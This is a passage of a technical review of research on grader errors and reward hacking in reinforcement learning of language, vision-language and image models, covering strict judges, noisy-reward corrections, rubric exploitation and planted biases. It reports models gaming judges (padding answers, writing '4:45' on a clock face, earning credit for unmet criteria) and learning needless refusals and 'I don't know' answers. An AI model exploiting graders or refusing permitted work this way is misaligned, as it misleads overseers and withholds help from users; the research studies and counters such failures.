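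Errors concentrated on one kind of question did spread to new questions of that kind. At its default setting, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted too many wrong answers for Llama to learn when to abstain, so Yue and Vance raised the judge's threshold until it accepted only 35% of Llama's answers from before training. The judge then accepted an answer only if it assigned a probability of about 0.98 or higher, and it assigned only 0.96 to "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic. Among the 750 training questions were 12 about capitals of former states that Llama answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. Llama was then tested on former-state capitals that were not in its training questions, and it replied "I don't know" to 98% of those it had previously answered correctly. It still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals.

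To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied a similarly strict judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers. The table shows how many capitals of former states each model refused to name after training, out of those it had named correctly before.

| Verdicts on the 12 training answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None rejected | 31% | 15% |
| Four rejected | 85% | 41% |
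| All rejected | 97% | 76% |

When the grader was more lenient and accepted as many answers as the answer key did, changing the same 12 verdicts raised Llama's refusal rate from 5% to 90%. The models could still produce the answers. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for about 95% of the questions it had refused.

These errors were false negatives, which only delayed learning in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, where the model could change its language or format and still earn the full reward. In this case, the model couldn't change the subject of the question, and "I don't know" earned a higher reward than a correct answer that the judge rejected.

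The usual measurements don't show the loss, which appears only in a breakdown by kind of question. Per hundred new questions, models trained with strict judges refused 25.5 that they had previously answered correctly, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections at the same rate. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because it rejected 10 or 11 of the same 12 answers.

A grader that applied the same rule to every kind of question did help. Before training, the researchers took 32 samples per question from the untrained model and used the majority answer as the key if at least 20 agreed. Models trained this way scored about as well as those trained with the real answer key and refused only about a tenth of the questions about former-state capitals. The cut-off of 20 was too lenient for one of the six combinations of model and question set, so a developer would still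 need some labelled questions to choose the cut-off.

Yue and Vance tested only short factual answers and found two lost categories, so image generators may behave differently. But a VLM that rejects most correct pictures of one animal chasing another is making the same sort of error. A developer could check for the effect by comparing pass rates for each kind of prompt before and after training.

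### Corrections and what they assume

If a developer knows the error rates, the simplest correction applies the pass-rate formula to each reward:

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J

The corrected reward is the grader's reward (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) minus its false positive rate (FPR), divided by J, the true positive rate minus the FPR. Its expected value is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. With an FPR of 0.3 and a J of 0.6, the reward for a pass becomes +1.17 and the reward for a fail becomes −0.5. These methods apply the correction after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies random variation.

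The correction doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. Egashira and colleagues say that one published method effectively changes the learning rate. That can still help when random errors have made updates too small for a fixed training budget. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates a single pair of error rates from a small labelled set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. It assumes that J is positive and that errors depend only on correctness. According to Gupta and Joshi, it gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics.

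Another method in their survey needs only the false-negative rate, which it estimates by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a second checker. It raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when errors added on purpose depended on the answer's format, but gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. The method failed when the wrong entries in the answer key came from the model's own mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

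A more direct approach is to change the verdicts themselves. In the same survey, using a small model to review only the rejected answers added 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. This can correct false negatives but not false positives, since accepted answers aren't reviewed. A more accurate grader doesn't always help much. One grader was far better than a standard mathematics checker at classifying answers, but it improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

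A developer can also use a slow but reliable grader for some of the training steps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, when the accurate checker was used every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the model usually kept using the trigger word, but combined it with correct arithmetic.

Moya and colleagues proved that some outside information of this kind is necessary. A grader can return the same verdicts whether everything it accepts is right or some of it is wrong. The training records are then identical, so a developer cannot tell which is the case from any analysis of the rewards, gradients or probabilities.

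One remedy uses audits to check whether accepted outputs are correct. The method estimates which change to the model would make the errors found in the audits more common, then takes a step in the opposite direction. Before applying that step, it removes any part that would slow the rise in the pass rate. The aim is for the model to replace errors with correct answers, not just produce fewer accepted outputs.

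One experiment tested audits of accepted answers on Qwen2-0.5B, using a task that involved replacing digits according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was correct only in those two digits. With ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of answers to new prompts passed, but only 2.2% were right. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of right answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

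The audits in this experiment were always correct, and the theory assumes that the grader makes no false negatives. Auditing also takes human time in every round of training. If a policy produces 256 outputs per round and nearly all pass, auditing a quarter of those that pass requires about 64 labels, or 11 minutes of one person's time at ten seconds per label.

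## What trained models exploit in visual graders

Many of the experiments above used grading errors that researchers had planted. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) instead used graders that developers already train with and examined how the generated images changed.

Janus-Pro, an open model that can both interpret and generate images, was trained for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards. The rewards were HPS (Human Preference Score), which predicts which pictures people will like; Grounding DINO, an object detector; ORM (outcome reward model), a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO.

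| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Preference and aesthetics | Object checks and match with the prompt | Striking backgrounds and oversaturated colours |
| Grounding DINO | Object checks | Preference, aesthetics and image quality | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM | Match with the prompt | Preference, aesthetics and image quality | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
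| HPS and Grounding DINO | Moderate gains on both | No clear fall | Still oversaturated |

These habits follow from what each grader measures. Scenery adds nothing to a detector's score and can make an object harder to find, while vivid colours tend to raise HPS. When HPS was the only reward, the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Three broader measures, including VQAScore, did not rise consistently under any reward.

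Malformed objects appeared under all four, including tennis rackets with impossible shapes, figures with duplicated limbs, and a human body with a bear's head.

### Defects that don't change the score

To find out why training didn't remove these defects, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair came from the same prompt, and people had judged one free of defects and the other defective. The table shows how often each grader scored the clean picture higher. Accuracy counts a tie as half a correct answer.

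| Grader | Clean picture higher | Tie | Malformed picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ImageReward, another preference model | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward, their remedy | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The detector and ORM each gave both pictures the same score in more than 70% of the pairs. For a prompt about rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, both pictures got 0.4 from the detector and 1.0 from ORM, presumably because a badly formed chair is still recognisable. When the scores differed, the clean picture usually scored higher, in 46 of 59 pairs for the detector and 39 of 53 for ORM. These graders are therefore mostly insensitive to defects rather than biased towards them.

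HPS never gave both pictures in a pair the same score, but it ranked 108 of the 202 pairs correctly, which is close to chance. GRPO turns every difference in HPS score into an update, so training can easily favour a malformed picture with brighter colours over a clean one.

The evidence suggests that training mostly failed to remove the malformed objects, although Hong and colleagues call them a form of reward hacking. On a separate measure of faithfulness to reality, the smaller Janus-Pro (one billion parameters) scored 0.76 before training and between 0.76 and 0.78 after training on any of the four rewards. By contrast, the lettering in Black and colleagues' animal pictures became more common because it raised the reward.

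### A prompt that looks for defects

ArtifactReward uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM, without changing its weights. Hong and colleagues started with about 200 labelled images and a one-line question about unrealistic artifacts as the prompt. In each round, the program finds images that the VLM misjudges, and a language model uses some of them to criticise and rewrite the prompt. The program then keeps the prompts that lead the VLM to assign the highest probability to the correct labels. One finished prompt includes instructions to check lighting, object placement and blending, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

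The VLM answers yes or no to whether the image has artifacts, and the reward is

ArtifactReward = P(no) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

The 80% accuracy is much higher than the other graders' accuracy. Because each pair shares a prompt, it also measures the kind of comparison that GRPO makes. But Hong and colleagues don't say whether the 202 pairs were separate from the images used to tune the prompt. If they overlapped, the figure is probably too high.

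They then repeated the training with ArtifactReward as an additional reward. They tested the models on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some general knowledge, such as knowing that mooncakes are a traditional Mid-Autumn Festival food. GPT-4o scores the pictures for consistency with the prompt (70% of the overall score), realism (20%) and aesthetics (10%). Each cell gives the score without ArtifactReward, then with it.

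| Reward | Realism, 1B model | Aesthetics, 1B model | Overall, 1B model | Overall, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| HPS | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 | 0.36 → 0.38 | 0.45 → 0.49 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.33 → 0.38 | 0.47 → 0.49 |
| ORM | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.37 → 0.40 | 0.49 → 0.51 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.38 → 0.40 | 0.52 → 0.52 |

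Adding ArtifactReward raised realism every time, but it lowered aesthetics when HPS was part of the reward, probably because the colours became less vivid. Even without ArtifactReward, all four rewards improved the smaller model's overall score. Training most clearly harmed the larger model when HPS was the only reward. Its overall score fell below the untrained model's, and its realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 while its aesthetics rose from 0.55 to 0.65.

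Hong and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained models. GPT-4o may have responded more to calmer colours than to better-formed objects, because VLMs are often poor at noticing malformed objects.

### How well VLMs detect defects

*SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 VLMs on 475 generated images with an obvious defect, such as a mangled hand, and 356 similar real photographs. The table shows how often five of the VLMs, and people, gave the right verdict. The last column is the Youden index calculated from those rates.

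| Grader | Defective images flagged | Real photographs passed | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 93.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 50.3% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 100% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 100% | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, without step-by-step reasoning | 1.5% | 100% | 0.01 |
| People | 100% | 99.5% | 0.995 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged nearly every defective image, but it also flagged half of the real photographs as defective. It chose the right location and description of the defect for only 53% of the defective images. Used as a reward, it would penalize many images that have no defects.

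Models like GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL can still be useful as graders despite their low figures, because a reward based on the probability of "no", like ArtifactReward, can rank pictures that get the same verdict.

*ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) also found that a few hundred labels can greatly improve a VLM's ability to detect defects. The system uses a separate prompt for each kind of defect, such as a deformed hand or an extra arm. It crops the image to the relevant area and shows the VLM similar labelled examples. When a language model wrote the prompts, it tended to recommend flagging only clear cases. This made detection worse because VLMs already flag too few defects, so the researchers added prompts to the search that encouraged more flagging. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the VLM in ArtifactReward, scored 38% lower in this system than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A stronger VLM might therefore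 improve ArtifactReward, at a higher cost per image.

### Higher scores that people didn't value

Human ratings are available for a different visual reward, a text reader's score. *GDRO* (2026), a paper on another training method, had 21 people compare pictures containing text. The image generator Flux.1-dev made the pictures before training and at two points during Flow-GRPO training on that score, which rose from 0.58 to 0.87 and then to 0.95.

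People mostly saw no difference in text accuracy between the trained models. For overall quality, they chose the untrained model's picture 33.1% of the time, the 0.87 model's 17.9% and the 0.95 model's 8.1%. The remaining votes went to GDRO's own model or were ties.

The text reader had trouble with slanted lettering. It gave one slanted but correct sign a score of 0.50, so training favoured large, upright letters. These eventually crowded out the rest of the scene, and in one case a map turned into a banner. Training on GenEval's detector produced nearly flat drawings. A separate VLM-based score for matching the prompt still rose, because GenEval's prompts mention only the objects and their attributes. (In Flow-GRPO's original experiments, a KL penalty prevented most of the loss of image quality.)

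A VLM that answers questions can be misled more directly, by text written in the picture. *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) describes a search for pictures that a VLM scores highly, without training the generator. The prompt was for an analogue clock showing 4:45, and the VLM was asked whether the clock showed that time. The search found a picture with "4:45" written on the clock face. Splitting the question into several simpler ones and adding up the scores worked better.

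However, models can also exploit graders that split a prompt into questions. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev with rewards based on a VLM's answers to a checklist for each prompt. Another VLM preferred the trained model's pictures to the original model's in only 36.6% of comparisons. The trained model's pictures had less detail and often lacked the requested style or scenery.

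Adding a preference reward raised the win rate to 58.9%, but the policy sometimes inserted objects that made a requirement easier to recognise. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The policy also drew a solid toy horse on the table.

After adding a reward for leaving out unrequested things, Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of their best model. The two recurring faults were garbled text that nobody had asked for and photographic realism in pictures that should have looked like illustrations. They wrote a VLM check for each fault and compared two ways of using the checks. Giving pictures extra reward for passing produced a win rate of 52.6%. Removing any above-average preference reward from pictures that failed, with no reward for passing, produced 63.5%.

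The difference makes sense, because extra reward for passing a check gives the policy another score to exploit. The veto may also suit ArtifactReward. But the model trained without either check had a win rate of 64.2%, so the veto didn't improve the overall result. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### Answering questions about images

A model that answers questions about images can also earn rewards without using the image properly. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL to answer harmless requests about images and refuse risky ones. They first trained each model on example answers, then used GRPO with one of three rewards.

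The *outcome-only* reward checks whether the model answered or refused, but not what it wrote. Refusing a risky request earns +3 and answering it earns −3. Answering a harmless request earns +1.5 and refusing it earns −1.5. A model that can't tell whether a request is risky therefore earns more on average by refusing whenever it puts the chance of risk above one in three. In the training set, 234 of 649 requests were risky, so refusing everything would earn an average of +0.12 per request, compared with −0.12 for answering everything.

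The reward also includes a penalty of 0.01 per word and a bonus of 0.1 for answers longer than five words. A 100-word answer to a harmless question earns 0.60, while a six-word answer earns 1.54, regardless of their content. If all eight answers in a GRPO group respond to a harmless question, their rewards usually differ only because of length, so training favours short answers even when they are less helpful.

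The *answer-aware* reward halves the weight of a similar score for answering or refusing and adds

keyword score = 3 × √(share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response)

A response that contains a quarter of the reference's words gets 1.5, and one that contains all of them gets 3. The third reward, which Yao and colleagues call *evidence-aware*, also checks whether the response refers to things in the image.

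The table gives the *reward hacking rate*, the share of answers that a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, classified as hacking. That model was instructed to count needless refusals, generic answers and other responses that look safe but don't do the task. The evidence-aware reward in the table uses keywords to check the image.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
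| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware, keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, but outcome-only training still made many of their answers worse. The judge also scored each answer from 0 to 10 and compared it with the answer the same model gave before reinforcement learning. For the 32B model, 54.9% of answers were judged worse after outcome-only training, while 18.3% were classified as hacking. The bias towards short answers could explain part of the gap, though Yao and colleagues didn't test this.

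With the answer-aware reward, the 32B model's average score rose by 0.22 points even though 26.4% of its answers got worse.

Adding ambiguous requests to the training and test sets raised the 2B model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward, which gives +2 for refusing an ambiguous request and only +0.5 for answering it. The incentive to refuse doesn't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose from 25.5% to 30.6% under the answer-aware reward, which favours answering.

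### Failures that earn more reward

A high hacking rate doesn't show whether reinforcement learning caused the hacking, because the model may have given the same bad answers before training. Yao and colleagues therefore measure the *Newly Rewarded Failure Rate* (NRFR). They take only the questions on which the model's answer earns more reward after training than before, and calculate how often the new answer is a hack.

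Suppose a model answers 100 questions and 40 of the answers are hacks, for a hacking rate of 40%. The new answer earns more reward than the old one on 50 questions, and 30 of those 50 new answers are hacks, so the NRFR is 60%. Since this is above 40%, hacks are more common among the answers whose reward increased than among the rest.

The NRFR was higher than the hacking rate for both the 2B and 32B models, under the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards. Yao and colleagues conclude that training actively created new failures. The measure doesn't quite establish that, because it doesn't account for whether the earlier answer was also a hack. If a model already refused unhelpfully, a shorter refusal can earn more reward and count as "newly rewarded". The comparison with earlier answers is stronger evidence that training on the outcome-only reward caused harm. To show the same thing, the NRFR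 would have to exclude questions the model had already failed.

### Why keyword evidence didn't help

In the keyword version of the evidence-aware reward, a VLM lists about 19 objects, people and actions per image before training. A response can earn up to 0.75 for mentioning the listed things, whether or not its claims about them are true. It loses reward for content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer, even if they add accurate detail. The policy can exploit both rules by naming familiar objects and avoiding other details.

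The reward with keyword checking had a higher hacking rate than the answer-aware reward at every model size, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. The test set had only 320 questions, so each difference amounts to 7 to 11 answers and could, on its own, be due to chance. The consistent direction is some evidence that keyword checking increased hacking.

Yao and colleagues then replaced the keyword check with Qwen3-VL-235B, which read the image and the response during training. It added 1 to the reward if the image supported the response's main claims, added 0.25 if it supported only some of them, and subtracted 1 if the response showed no understanding of the image. They instructed the judge not to count a mere list of objects in a refusal. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% with the answer-aware reward to 8.5%.

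The paper concludes that visual evidence helps only when the check is reliable. This is plausible because a VLM, unlike a word list, can compare a claim with the image. But the experiments tested keywords on safety questions and the VLM judge on questions about charts, so the task changed along with the checker. The chart experiment also used the same VLM to grade answers during training and to measure hacking afterwards, so the measured hacking rate could be too low if the policy learned to exploit the VLM's mistakes.

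All the hacking rates in the study depend on this judge, which belongs to the same model family as the policies. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that its biases may affect the results and report no human check of its verdicts. If it wrongly flagged 10% of good answers, most of the 11.9% hacking rate for the 32B model with the answer-aware reward would be judging errors. Comparisons between rewards are more trustworthy than the individual rates, provided the judge makes similar errors on each policy's answers.

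### Testing whether the model uses the video

Another way to test whether a model uses visual evidence is to change the evidence. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B on multiple-choice questions about videos, rewarding it mainly for correct answers. Xu shuffled the video frames and measured how often the model's answer stayed the same. The rate was about 75% early in training and rose to about 91% between roughly steps 16 and 24. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve.

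Xu also tried subtracting a penalty when an answer was correct and stayed the same after shuffling the frames. The larger of two penalties reduced the share of unchanged answers to 48%, but accuracy on the original videos fell from 82% to 55%. Xu thinks much of the lost accuracy came from answers that the model had reached without using the video properly. Some of it may have been real ability, because the penalty also discourages the model from answering correctly both times when frame order doesn't matter, as with a question about the colour of a car.

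The timing of the penalty also mattered. Starting the smaller penalty before the rise reduced the share of unchanged answers to 60%, while starting it after the rise left the share between 78% and 88%. These results come from one model and one kind of change to the video, so the useful time to start the penalty may differ for other models or other changes.

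## Exploited judges and incomplete rubrics in text training

When a language model grades written answers against a rubric, the reward can be too high for two reasons. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may not cover the answer's faults. A better judge helps with the first problem but not much with the second.

### The same policy under a weak and a strong judge

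Mahmoud and colleagues studied the two failures separately. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then repeated the run with GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate but more expensive judge. They did the same with science questions. Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the trained models' answers against the same rubrics.

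The table shows how the two judges compared with the majority verdict of this panel before training. The figures are shares of all verdicts.

| Judge | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly refused, medicine | Wrongly credited, science | Wrongly refused, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The false-positive rate is higher when measured as a share of unmet criteria. The untrained model met roughly 30% of the medical criteria, so GPT-4o-mini passed about 15% of the unmet ones and GPT-OSS-120B about 7%. Their Youden indices are roughly 0.63 and 0.82, respectively. If the errors were random, even the weaker judge would only slow training.

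The reference here is a panel of models, as in most studies of rubric rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against about 3,200 expert verdicts per field on older models' answers. They measured agreement by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1. The panel therefore agreed with the experts no better than the strong judge did, and it isn't necessarily right when the two disagree.

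### The exploitation rate

A rising reward usually mixes real improvement with credit for criteria that the answers don't meet. To estimate the second part, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy on 300 prompts every 25 training steps and looked only at criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous test:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

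If the judge newly credits 20 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 13 of them, the rate is 65%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion keeps the rate conservative, but the measure leaves out criteria that lose credit. An inconsistent judge would newly credit some unmet criteria at every test even if the policy had stopped changing, so part of the rise may only mean that real improvement had stopped.

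The scores are clearer evidence of harm. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the same policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed near that score. Using larger policies did not reduce exploitation of GPT-4o-mini. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

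*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same divergence with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B. On the hardest HealthBench prompts, GPT-4o-mini's score for the answers climbed to 72%. The score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much to run, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. If Sonnet were only stricter, its scores would be lower throughout, but they wouldn't fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

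Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no criterion is always a target. Every answer in a group is graded on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the scores comparable. On a science test, Sonnet's score still fell from its peak, but by 16.4 points instead of 21.5.

### How judges credit what isn't there

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each wrongly credited criterion, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three kinds. One medical rubric requires an answer to state that plasma increases more than red blood cells during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The last column gives invented answers that could wrongly pass this criterion.

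| Kind of error | Share | Answer that could wrongly pass |
|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma increases more than red cells." |
| The judge treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | "Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy." |
| The judge matches the topic or a related idea, not the exact claim | 29.4% | "Blood volume rises in pregnancy." |

The judge's instructions already said to fail a criterion if any part was missing, so that instruction alone doesn't prevent the first kind of error. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors overall as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training.

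Fan and Yoon tested more directly whether credit depends on what an answer contains. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met one criterion but keep the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the general remarks and kept the required content, they credited it 93.1% and 95.0% of the time, respectively.

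To prevent this, they have the judge give each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. Together with their other changes, this raised accuracy on a set of medical research questions by 6 to 20 points over ordinary rubric training. The experiment's design makes it hard to say how much of the gain came from the three scores.

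### Planting a bias to see when training finds it

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of every answer, so it is hard to tell when exploitation begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias instead. They trained Qwen3-4B with two judges, both running on Qwen3.5-27B. One marked the answer against the rubric and the other looked for a chosen feature:

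training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

The features were particular words or phrases, a kindly tone, self-praise and a fixed layout. The researchers tried each one on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following prompts. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias.

| Planted bias | Training prompts | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
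|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Wording | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Wording | Instruction following | 1.09 | 116 |
| Layout | Instruction following | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Instruction following | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in poor answers. Self-praise had the lowest ratios and took longest to spread, probably because training towards better answers was also making it rarer. The features fall in the same order in both sets of prompts, although three runs per set is a small sample.

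Once exploitation began, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The layout spread more slowly. Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The damage also varied by bias. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. With the other two exploited biases, the score still rose slightly, to 43.2 and 44.4. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, the policy scored lower after training with any of the three exploited biases than it had before training.

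Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for exploitation in the training logs. It reads prompts, answers, rubrics and the combined score, but isn't told which bias the researchers planted. It compares early answers with late ones, hypothesizes a shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is at different steps, and narrows down when it began. The better of two versions found the exploitation in all six runs and estimated its start to within 20 steps on average, for about five cents per run. A simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

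All six runs contained exploitation, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Planted phrases and layouts are also easier to count than vague medical claims that pass for precise ones. A model also produced the rubric score used to measure true quality. Two of the researchers graded a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

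### A stopping signal without an outside judge

Marking every test answer with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's system prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how likely the policy would be to write those same answers with and without the rubric:

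gap = average of [log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | prompt, rubric)]

Each logarithm is an average over the answer's tokens. If the average is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the policy already writes the way it would if it were given the rubric.

This is useful because answers written with the rubric are good, at least by the rubric's standard. Even before training, the panel scored them 0.75 in medicine, compared with 0.25 for answers written without the rubric. They stayed good throughout training, so the policy had a steady target.

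In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score always peaked at or near the end, so it provided no signal for stopping early. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have left policies of three sizes at most 0.13 percentage points below their best panel scores. Stopping at the training judge's peak would have left them 0.45 to 1.81 points below, so using the gap had a small benefit in these runs.

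The gap can't reveal faults that the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept improving to the end, yet when the judges compared answers without the rubric, they rated the final policy's worse than the untrained model's.

### Better with the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues compared those two models on 500 medical prompts. When given the rubric, the panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

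| Quality, rated without the rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward including content. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or other faults carried only 8.6%. A language model sorted the criteria and left the rest unclassified. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

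During training, the share of content criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. At those weights, the first change adds about 13.4 points to the score and the second subtracts less than 0.2. Safety disclaimers became much more common, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The judges' instructions probably exaggerated the reversal. Under them, a long answer with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate one, and the factual correctness scale counted errors. Longer answers contained more wrong claims, but the share of claims that were wrong barely changed as the policy met more content criteria, so much of the fall in factual correctness may come from the extra length. The preference was also weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the judges chose the untrained model's answer in about 57% of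 comparisons, excluding ties. Ratings from patients or doctors would be a better test, but the study has none for these answers.

Rubrics can also train a policy better when their writer has a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which a policy scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written with a reference answer, and 32.0 when trained on rubrics written without one.

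### When small points make up for a missing big one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the criteria rather than to missing ones. In a weighted sum, an answer that omits the most important advice can make up the lost points by meeting easier, less important criteria. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", a policy trained this way wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury its advice to seek care in a long text.

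The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and changed only how the reward combined the criteria. They measured *coverage* (the ordinary HealthBench score) and *appropriateness* (a score on physician-written criteria kept out of training). The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
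| Weighted sum, with a tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The tighter limit made answers 42% shorter but barely helped, so length alone wasn't the cause. Edits to the untrained model's answers show the incentive more clearly. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. When the criteria were grouped, naming an item no longer raised the reward.

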